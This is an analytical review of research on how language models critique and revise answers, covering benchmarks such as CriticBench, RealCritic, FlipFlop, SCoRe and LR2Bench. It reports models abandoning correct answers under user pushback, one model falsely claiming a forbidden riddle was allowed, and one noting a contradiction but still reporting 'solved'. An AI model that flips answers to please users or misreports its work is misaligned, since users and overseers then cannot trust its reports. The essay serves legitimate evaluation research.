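The stored responses are right 48.4% of the time, so GPT-4's corrections improved them a lot. But GPT-4 and the other three models would all have done better by ignoring the stored responses and answering the questions themselves.

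In the last column, the model revises only the responses that oracle labels mark as wrong. Lin and colleagues write that even this does worse than direct generation for the more advanced models, "from LLaMa-2-70b to GPT-4". But their results show the opposite for GPT-4, which scored 74.8% with revision and 74.3% with direct generation, and for LLaMa-2-70b chat, which gained about four points.

GPT-4's half-point lead is still unimpressive, because the labels ensure that every response that was already right stays right. Suppose GPT-4 had the same labels but solved each wrongly answered question from scratch, without seeing the faulty response. It would get the 74.3% of questions it can solve, plus any it can't solve but where the stored response is right. If more than 18 of the roughly 1,850 right responses are to questions GPT-4 can't solve, solving afresh beats correcting. GPT-4 fails about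 a quarter of the questions overall, so there are very likely more than 18, and reading the faulty answer probably did more harm than good.

### Whose mistakes the model is judging

Most of the responses in CriticBench come from models other than the one under test, and some tested models, such as Phi-2 and Mistral, wrote none of them. A high critique score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its own mistakes. The zero-shot prompts (those without worked examples) further blur the difference between criticising one's own answer and criticising another model's. They use the instruction "review your previous answer", the same wording as in the self-review experiments by Huang and colleagues, even when another model wrote the answer.

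Lin and colleagues examine self-critique by picking out the cases where a model judged its own responses. They find that a weaker model sometimes judges a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model does, or better. Their abstract reports this as "weaker models can surprisingly surpass stronger ones in their self-critique", which could be misread as saying that weaker models are better at reviewing their own work.

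A weaker model may score higher than a stronger one at critiquing the stronger model's answers because the stronger model approves its own kind of mistake. The weaker model may also just say "wrong" more often, which can raise its F1 score. Lin and colleagues write only that the weaker models' critique "might" surpass the stronger models' self-critique.

They also find many questions where the model's verdict was right but its own answer and its correction were both wrong, and take this as a sign that the model knows things it doesn't express when answering. Some of these correct verdicts must be luck, because there are only two possible verdicts but many possible answers to a mathematics question.

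### Scoring a critique by the repair it leads to

A model can judge a solution correctly but explain its verdict poorly. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B criticise solutions to mathematics problems in the CriticBench format, and graduate students in science and engineering read the critiques. In 26.0% of cases the verdict was right but the critique was poor, for instance because it blamed the wrong step.

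The students also rated 14.6% of critiques as good even though the verdict was wrong, but the marking scheme was lenient in these cases. A critique counted as poor only if its analysis contradicted its verdict, so one that overlooked an error and consistently approved the solution would pass.

In RealCritic, the model criticises a solution step by step, stops at the first error, and writes a corrected solution that keeps the steps before the error. The score is the share of correct final answers. Tang and colleagues used eight datasets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, and tested models in two conditions. In self-critique, the model reviews a solution it has just written. In cross-critique, it reviews one of 2,093 stored solutions by other models, about half of them correct. They took the incorrect solutions from strong models, whose errors come with detailed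 reasoning, and the correct ones from weak models, whose working is often muddled.

| Model | Solves directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique (start: about 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

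Every model improved the stored solutions on average, but only o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, improved its own. The other five changed more of their own answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. However, the two conditions had different starting scores. About half of the stored solutions were wrong, whereas Qwen2.5-72B solved 96.7% of the GSM8K questions directly, so self-critique could add at most 3.3 points there.

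o1-mini's gain of 3.3 points is an average over very uneven results. It rose by 24.0 points on College Math and 19.4 on ARC (school science questions), and fell by 23.1 on GPQA and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM, two other multiple-choice sets. Its first attempts on the two datasets with the largest gains were strangely bad. It scored 68.1% on ARC, where the other five models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%, and 20.1% on College Math, where they scored at least 40.1%. Self-critique brought it to roughly where the others had started. Perhaps the marking program rejected some first answers because of their format.

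Without ARC and College Math, o1-mini's score falls by an average of 2.9 points. But some of the gain seems not to be an artefact, because review added 10.1 points on the competition problems in MATH and 6.4 on those in OlympiadBench, where o1-mini's first attempts were competitive with the best of the other models.

Tang and colleagues attribute every model's losses on GPQA and MMLU-STEM to the specialised knowledge these questions require. The prompt may also have contributed, since it introduces every question as "a math problem", including the ones about biology. It also says that a student wrote the solution, even in RealCritic's self-critique condition, where the model wrote it. CriticBench mostly did the reverse, presenting someone else's work to the model as its own. To test whether the label itself matters, an experimenter would have to show models the same error under both labels.

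Even when a benchmark scores the repair, a model can still solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues wrote a check for models that solve first and criticise afterwards, or that point out an error and then work around it. They left it out of the standard procedure because reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the rules. But the check covers only the text of the critique. A reasoning model such as o1-mini can work out the answer in its hidden trace, compare it with the student's, and then write a step-by-step critique.

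#### Swapping the critique and keeping the model

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can give feedback, compare two answers, correct an answer, and judge someone else's feedback. It covers nine tasks, including translation, summaries, chat, mathematics and code. To measure what a critique contributes, it has the same model revise the same answer with different critiques or with none. Lan, Zhang and colleagues first released the benchmark as CriticBench, in the same month as Lin and colleagues' benchmark of that name, which has caused some confusion.

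On mathematics and code, the tested models' corrections were right 14.4% of the time with no feedback, 13.0% with the model's own feedback, and 43.7% with feedback that people had checked and edited. The model's own feedback helped a little on open-ended tasks such as summaries, raising the average quality score from 5.16 to 5.48 out of 10. The human-checked feedback raised it to 7.12.

The 43.7% figure overstates what a good critic could achieve. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the mathematics and coding feedback, which people then edited, so the feedback may have revealed much of the solution. In that condition, the benchmark measures feedback-driven correction, as in Reflexion's retry loops.

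### Judging other people's work as a skill of its own

Most of these objections concern what a critique score shows about self-reflection, so they matter much less to someone who wants a critic. A teacher who uses a model to mark homework is always asking it to check someone else's work. It doesn't matter if the model does this by solving the problem again and comparing the results, as long as the mark is right. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a critique benchmark for models that also handle images, mentions feedback on students' answers and essays as one use.

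Testing whether models can find errors also matters for the oversight of AI systems. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. A program can't check a mathematical proof this way, and as Pandit and colleagues point out, human experts can't read every attempt a model makes during training. A model that reliably finds the faulty step could grade those attempts. The same ability would help people supervise work they can't fully check themselves.

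For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems, mostly proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. The models made all the errors themselves, whereas the makers of some earlier benchmarks edited mistakes into correct solutions. GPT-5 was the best judge, with a balanced F1 of 85.8 for grading individual steps and 69.7 for finding the first wrong step. Weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct, and one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 18.4 on individual steps.

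*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that its new method and its baseline both find around 90% of the errors in Hard2Verify. This figure is recall, which doesn't account for false alarms, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5's 85.8. Still, it suggests that the benchmark is getting easy.

VerifierBench is a harder and more recent test, part of a benchmark suite that Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AdvancedMathBench*. It contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each with expert judgements. A second model compares the tested model's critique with the experts' analysis, so a right verdict for the wrong reason doesn't count. This second model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

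| Model | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1 | 65.1 | 78.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 76.0 | 64.9 | 78.9% | 55.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 82.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 55.2 | 94.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 93.8% | 35.0% |

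Grading only the verdict raised balanced F1 by 9.0 points on average, which confirms Tang and colleagues' complaint about CriticBench. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every proof, including about three in five of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and its wrong rejections were nearly always over trivial matters, such as notation or a step that mathematicians conventionally omit. Kong and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so the best current scores may be higher.

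On 31 problems where the models had both written and judged proofs, skill at proving barely predicted balanced F1 (a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order). It did predict how well a model rejected invalid proofs (0.78), but the better provers also tended to reject more valid ones. These correlations are rough because they cover only 11 models. They are consistent with CriticBench's finding that judging and answering are overlapping but distinct abilities, which makes it risky to infer one from the other.

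### When nobody asks for a critique

In every test so far, the experimenter asks the model to look for faults, so the model never has to decide that something needs checking. That decision is a large part of spontaneous reflection. Tests that leave out the request give some idea of how much the request matters.

For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other contains a detail that makes it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that end moving down. The prompt didn't warn the models about the impossible versions, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

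GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then disregarded the gauge reading, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Haiku 4.5 used the gauge reading without comment. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems, but they mentioned the flaw in all 12 replies. A program that read only the status would wrongly count these replies as missed flaws.

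Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with the status "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They added no instruction to check the problem.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" on offer | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
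| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

A form with a box for defects was enough to get the models to raise almost every objection. Some of this is better reporting of flaws they had already noticed. But in most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so the new form probably also made it check more. Opus 5's increase is less certain than it looks, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in earlier runs with the original form, and nobody knows why that number dropped to 12. The new form also reduced how many of the 30 possible problems were solved, from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

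The flaws in this experiment are in the question, so it doesn't show whether a model would notice a mistake in its own working. It matters for critique benchmarks because asking a model for defects, even indirectly, can take it from raising almost no objections to catching almost every flaw. A score obtained this way may therefore greatly overstate how often the model would object without being asked.

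How often models object unprompted also depends on the material. *RPCBench* (2026) gives models requests for recommendations that rest on a false premise. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged the premise in 58% to 60% of cases. When they objected, they were usually good at locating the problem. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives flawed inputs to models that handle both text and images, and they raised no objection in about two-thirds of cases.

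## Asking a model to review its own answer with no new information

In prompted self-review, nothing tells the model whether its answer is right. Researchers test it in two main ways. In the two-step version, the model answers, then rereads the question and its answer and writes a final version. In the three-step version, the model answers, criticises the answer without changing it, and then writes a final answer with the critique in its prompt. This needs another model call, but when a review fails, an experimenter can read the critique to see whether the model missed the mistake or found it and failed to fix it.

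### How the request works as a hint

A request to check an answer can look like evidence that the answer is wrong, even when it isn't, because models learn from text that people wrote, and people seldom question an answer for no reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and that in ordinary conversation people ask "are you sure?" three times as often after a wrong answer as after a right one. The question should then lower that chance to 4/(4 + 3), or about 57%. In an experiment that asks the question after every answer, the chance stays at 80%, but the conversation contains no sign of this.

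Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured the effect in what they call the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. On average the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. The wording mattered a lot:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
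|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| A user with a PhD in linguistics disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

The first two lines ask for a review neutrally, while the other three claim that the answer is wrong. Even the neutral requests lowered scores by 7 to 8 points. The models changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so their revisions weren't random. But they started with more right answers than wrong ones, and a wrong answer can still be wrong after it is changed.

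These models date from 2023, but pushback still affects newer ones. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when users repeatedly push back, strong reasoning models most often fail by keeping a correct chain of reasoning but giving a wrong final answer.

*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) argues that repeatedly asking a model for a new answer also hints that its earlier ones were wrong. In the paper's single-round protocol, GPT-3.5 answers a question four times independently, criticises each answer, and then reads all four answers and critiques before writing a final one. A control run leaves out the critiques. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the critiques raised a score for similarity to good reference answers from 60.7 in the control run to 72.8, compared with 66.8 for a single answer. On HotpotQA, they lowered accuracy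 from 80.8% in the control run to 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for a single answer.

Li and colleagues also tried the usual sequential version, in which the model sees its earlier answers before writing the next. They report no significant difference between the two versions, but on HotpotQA without critiques, the sequential version scored 69.7%, 11 points below the independent one. One would expect this gap if repeating a question works as a hint. The single-round protocol doesn't completely remove the hint, because its last prompt presents the four answers as a conversation in which the user keeps asking the same question.

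The critiques helped most when the first answers were bad. A follow-up on HotpotQA used ten candidate answers per question, some based on doctored source texts. Critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

### What a fair test requires

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and set out conditions for showing that a model can improve its answers by itself:

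- The procedure uses no oracle labels.
- The same model writes the answer and the review, with the same information both times.
- The first answer is the best that the model can give with that information.

Before claiming that review is worth using, an experimenter has to compare it with other methods that use similar amounts of compute, such as self-consistency. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend scoring the critiques directly and using a strong review prompt before reporting a failure, since a weak prompt can make a capable model look incapable.

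The Self-Refine experiment did not meet the last condition because its first prompt lacked an instruction. Some experiments on harmful text have the same problem, because the model is told to avoid harm only when it revises.

Among papers published up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work that met these conditions and showed that prompted self-review succeeds in general tasks. They allow for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name by answering a separate question about where that person was born.

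In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) reports a result that seems to be the opposite of FlipFlop's. Lee challenged answers to multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the token limit for the reply. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy barely changed. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and made 13.6% wrong, and accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. Lee concludes that short replies hide self-correction.

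This is a good reason to allow long replies when testing how models respond to pushback. But the first answer in this experiment involved no written reasoning, because Lee took the letter the model rated most likely. The long reply was the model's first chance to work through the question. A first answer with 1,024 tokens of reasoning might have scored just as high, so the gain may come from reasoning rather than review.

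### Tasks where the answer is easy to check

Stav and colleagues tested five recent models on tasks chosen to give review a better chance of helping. They used the two-step version for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and three word games, and the three-step version for BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Their prompts avoid most of the pressure in FlipFlop. The BBEH critique prompt, for instance, tells the model not to assume its answer is right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if the reasoning is sound.

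| Accuracy before → after review (%) | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 234 formulas | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers, about 500 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice, 400 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
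| HLE, multiple choice, 200 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

"Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the preview model partway through.

The SAT results are the strongest evidence here that prompted self-review can work. Mistral Large corrected 32.5% of all its answers, half of the wrong ones, and changed 2.1% from right to wrong. No other model changed more than 0.4% from right to wrong. But self-review can fail even when answers are easy to check, because the model also has to be able to carry out the check. Colourings of a network are easy to check too, yet in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected most of its valid ones.

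On multiple-choice questions, review was much less selective about which answers it changed. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones, which left its score nearly unchanged. On HLE, it kept only 5 of its 22 right answers but corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones, so its total rose to 27. This looks more like answering again from scratch than like checking, and answering again does little harm to a score when so few answers were right to begin with.

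To see which kinds of task benefit from review, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 sub-tasks of BBEH for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task needs. The average gain from review had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. Review lowered the score by 4.3 points on the film recommendation task, which was rated low on both.

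The correlation is loose, however. Ease of verification predicted the gain significantly for only three of the five models, and averaging over models tends to make such correlations look stronger. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, although the judges thought their answers fairly hard to verify. Perhaps a second round of reasoning helped more on those puzzles than checking the answer did.

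The word games have no single right answer, so reviewing means reconsidering a move. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Some differences in game scores are noise. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it changed 0.0% of its guesses, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent.

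#### How fair the comparison was

Stav and colleagues used no labels and made sure the review prompts added no facts or constraints. But the first answers may not have been the best the models could give. For SAT, they first asked the model for values that satisfy every clause (one of the short conditions that make up the formula), but told it to go through the clauses one by one only in the review prompt. On the open BBEH questions, they called the model "a precise short-answer engine" in the first prompt, but told it to write its reasoning before the answer in the last one. Some of the gain may come from instructions that could have been in the first prompt. Adding "check every clause before you answer" to the first SAT prompt would be a simple way to test this.

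Stav and colleagues also left self-consistency and other ways to use the same computation to future work. Three-step review takes three model calls, which on BBEH or HLE could instead produce three independent answers for a vote. Voting is awkward for SAT because many different sets of values can satisfy one formula, but a model could write two candidates and check both. The results therefore show that review often beats a single answer, but not that it is the best use of the extra calls.

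#### When there is nothing to check

Rereading a question does not help much if the model has stored the wrong fact. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B short trivia questions and collected 81 errors that remained after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user's message contained the right answer, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording.

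The test was hard because these errors had already survived one retry and the model had been told not to change its answer unless it was sure the answer was wrong. But bare challenges such as "I think that's wrong" also fixed few errors, and they made the model abandon right answers. A model can check a multiplication using only the numbers in the problem, but it usually has nothing to check a half-remembered date against.

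### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested separately whether a model can detect that a solution is wrong, locate the faulty step, and repair the answer. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, and Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions back.

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors | Detected | Repaired | Repaired after naming the faulty step |
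|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

Li calls it a paradox that the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. DeepSeek repaired only five errors, and three more would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. DeepSeek also failed fewer problems, and those were probably harder on average than the ones GPT-3.5 failed. A fairer comparison would use only problems that all three models failed.

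The evidence about depth is weaker still. Each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek classified 44% of its errors as misreadings of the problem, 33% as faulty logic and 22% as miscalculations. No split of 30 errors gives those percentages, but nine errors split into four, three and two would.

Only wrong solutions went back for review, so the results don't show how many right answers these models would have made wrong. This matters most for DeepSeek, the strongest model. If it had reviewed every solution, changing 6 of its 470 right answers to wrong ones would have outweighed its five corrections. GPT-3.5 could have lost up to 44 of its 332 right answers and still improved its score. The detection rates also leave out right answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

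Li also writes that pointing to the faulty step hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight. The models guessed the faulty step themselves, so any drop doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who found that giving the true location helps.

Claude's row is the most informative because the model repaired 43 errors but detected only 15. This means that when asked for a verdict, it had approved at least 28 of the solutions it repaired. The repair prompt told it to check each step and write a corrected solution, and it probably solved those problems again without identifying what had gone wrong. A successful revision therefore doesn't prove that the model noticed a mistake.

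### When the model knows that it failed

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) instead gave models an open-ended task with strict rules. The models had to write four new trick questions like those psychologists use in the Cognitive Reflection Test. For example, if a bat costs $1 more than a ball and the two cost $1.10 together, what does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Each new question must be simple, have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and not copy the existing test.

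Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, produced valid questions 23% of the time on average. After they reflected and tried again, the average was 44%. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

This study tests feedback-driven correction, although its title suggests prompted self-review. Three of the eight models graded the questions that all eight had written. Only the failed questions went back to the models that wrote them, with a prompt asking the model to explain why each had failed, so the model was told that those questions were bad. The description of the procedure doesn't specify whether the model also learned which rule it had broken, but notice of the failure is itself external feedback. The score could not fall, because questions that passed the first time stayed in the total.

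When a model's retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that 74.7% would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The models therefore repeated their failures about 11 percentage points more often than chance, but most of the 85.4% reflects how common those failures were. Simply retrying worked about as well as two of the three reflection strategies. The third, in which the model wrote an explanation of the failure, did slightly better.

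In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double every day. It was not allowed to copy riddles from the test, but it wrongly wrote that this one was not part of it. After the failure, it gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle again.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight small models extra help by showing them the correct answer to each question they had missed. The models wrote themselves a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan treat this as an upper limit on what such models could do without the answer. The limit isn't strict, because a model might be able to redo a calculation correctly but not write a useful hint.

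### Training a model to revise

Developers can also train the second attempt directly, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, their model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset. After a review prompt that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", its accuracy fell to 41.4%, because 4.6% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

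Showing the model examples of good revisions did not help much. One version learned to leave every answer unchanged, so it scored 55.0% both before and after review. Training on a fixed collection of faulty solutions made the model better at correcting the mistakes in the collection but worse at correcting new ones it made itself. A test of reflection that uses errors from another source may therefore misjudge how well a model corrects its own.

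The method that worked, called SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and training makes them more likely. The model practises on its own mistakes in two stages:

1. It learns to write a better second answer while its first answers stay close to those of the original model. Otherwise, it tends to put everything into the first answer and then repeat it.
2. It earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus when the second improves on the first.

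After this training, reviewing its answers raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. About 14 points of this 15.6-point improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of answers changed from right to wrong fell to 1.4%, which implies that the model corrected 5.8%, only slightly more than the original 4.6%. During training, a program compared the model's answers with the known ones, but the model had no such help in the test.

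### Checking on request and checking unasked

Review is most likely to help when the model can carry out a check that is easier than the original task, as with SAT problems, or when its first answer was hurried or unreliable. A neutral prompt and room to reason also help. Review is unlikely to help with facts the model doesn't know, or on questions it already answers well, where there are few errors to fix and many correct answers that review could make wrong. Even when review helps, putting the checking instructions in the first prompt may work as well with one fewer model call.

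None of this shows that a model would check its work without being asked. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), models followed a small program that updates two counters and said whether one of them would end up past a threshold. A user then either disputed the answer and asked for it again or, in the control, only asked for it again. The two models below ran with little or no extended reasoning.

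Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out intermediate values in 15% of its control replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, it did so in 70–91% of replies, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the right answer. It could already do the check but mostly did not until it was challenged. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly responded to the same challenges by switching its answer without showing any work. When the user confidently stated the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

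A large gain from prompted self-review may even suggest that a model reflects poorly without a prompt. Mistral Large repaired about a third of its SAT answers once a prompt told it to check the clauses, so it had either not checked them the first time or not checked them well. Gemini Pro gained only three points, because it was already right on 97% of the formulas. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons, which would leave few errors to fix in review. But a model that got everything right on the first try without checking would show the same small gain.

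## Puzzles meant to require assumptions and backtracking

To test spontaneous reflection, an experimenter has to give the model something that needs checking without providing feedback or asking it to check. Chen, Wei and colleagues designed LR2Bench to do this, objecting that earlier benchmarks, including CriticBench, mainly measure how models respond to feedback. LR2Bench consists of puzzles in which a solver is likely to make an assumption, run into a contradiction and backtrack, all within one response.

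The puzzles are constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of variables, the values each variable can take, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In a 4×4 Sudoku, the variables are the 16 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 4, and the constraints forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or 2×2 box. Graph colouring and Boolean satisfiability are also constraint satisfaction problems.

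A solver can make progress on these problems by deducing or by guessing. If only one digit fits in a cell, the solver can deduce that it belongs there and won't have to change it later. Otherwise, the solver can guess a digit and carry on. If the guess leaves another cell with no possible digit, the solver backtracks to the guess and tries a different digit. A puzzle therefore tests backtracking only at points where the solver can't deduce another digit.

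### What LR2Bench contains

The benchmark has 850 puzzles of six types, mostly from newspapers and puzzle websites. The last three columns show the share of puzzles each model solved completely in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview are reasoning models, and GPT-4o is not.

| Puzzle | Number | Task | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 150 | Fill a grid with words that fit the clues | 24.7% | 16.7% | 1.3% |
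| Acrostic | 100 | Answer clues whose letters form a hidden quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logic puzzle | 200 | Use clues to match, say, people with dates | 41.0% | 42.5% | 3.5% |
| Cryptogram | 100 | Decode a quotation in which each letter stands for another | 13.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Sudoku | 200 | Fill a 4×4 or 9×9 grid | 50.0% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Drop quote | 100 | Put each column's letters in the right rows to reveal a quotation | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
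| Average of the six types | | | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% |

These models are long out of date, but the interpretation of their scores still matters. The reasoning models' lead was largest on Sudoku and logic puzzles, which Chen, Wei and colleagues say rely heavily on reflection. They attribute the lead to the ability to check several constraints and backtrack.

They scored each answer in four ways. The completion ratio is the share of a puzzle's parts (cells, words or letters) that the model filled in, and subtask accuracy is the share it filled in correctly. Partial match counts a puzzle as solved if at least half of its parts are right, and exact match only if all of them are. If a model fills in all ten blanks of a Sudoku but gets two wrong, its completion ratio is 100% and its subtask accuracy is 80%, so the answer passes partial match but fails exact match.

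GPT-4o got 43.7% of the parts right and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, got 41.3%, but o1-mini solved 9.1% of the puzzles completely and GPT-4o only 3.2%. This fits the idea that GPT-4o could find plausible pieces but didn't make them agree with one another. Still, some gap between the two measures is inevitable. A model that fills each cell correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a grid with 50 blanks only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Errors in a real Sudoku are not independent, because one wrong digit leads to others, but a longer puzzle still gives a model more chances to fail through any kind of slip, including ones unrelated to reflection.

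#### Looping and giving up

In many transcripts, a model notices a contradiction but keeps restating it in similar sentences until it reaches its length limit, instead of going back to an earlier assumption. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how much of each response was repetition, and found that models that repeated themselves more completed fewer puzzles. Their settings may have made this worse, because every model except the two o1 models always wrote its most likely next token, which can encourage repetition.

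They also read 50 cryptogram responses from each of two reasoning models. QwQ-32B-Preview reached its length limit in 15 and gave up with a partial answer in 26. DeepSeek-R1 stopped searching and gave its best guess in 39. It solved only 4% of the cryptograms but had a completion ratio of 100%, so a model can have a high completion ratio even if it often abandons its search.

### A Sudoku that needs no guess

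Chen, Wei and colleagues illustrate reflection with QwQ-32B-Preview's attempt at this puzzle:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | 3 | | 1 |
| Row 2 | | | 4 | |
| Row 3 | | 2 | | |
| Row 4 | 3 | | 1 | |

The model writes that the top-left cell could be 2 or 4, and assumes 2. The third cell of that row then has to be 4, but the cell directly below it is already 4. The model concludes that its assumption was wrong and puts 4 in the top-left cell. Nobody told it to check, so this is spontaneous reflection.

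But the puzzle never required an assumption. Forced moves are enough:

1. Row 1 lacks 2 and 4. Column 3 already has a 4, so the third cell is 2 and the first is 4.
2. The top-right box now has 1, 2 and 4, so row 2 ends in 3. That row still lacks 1 and 2. Column 2 already has a 2, so the second cell is 1 and the first is 2.
3. Column 1 now lacks only 1 and column 3 lacks only 3. With those filled in, row 3 lacks only 4.
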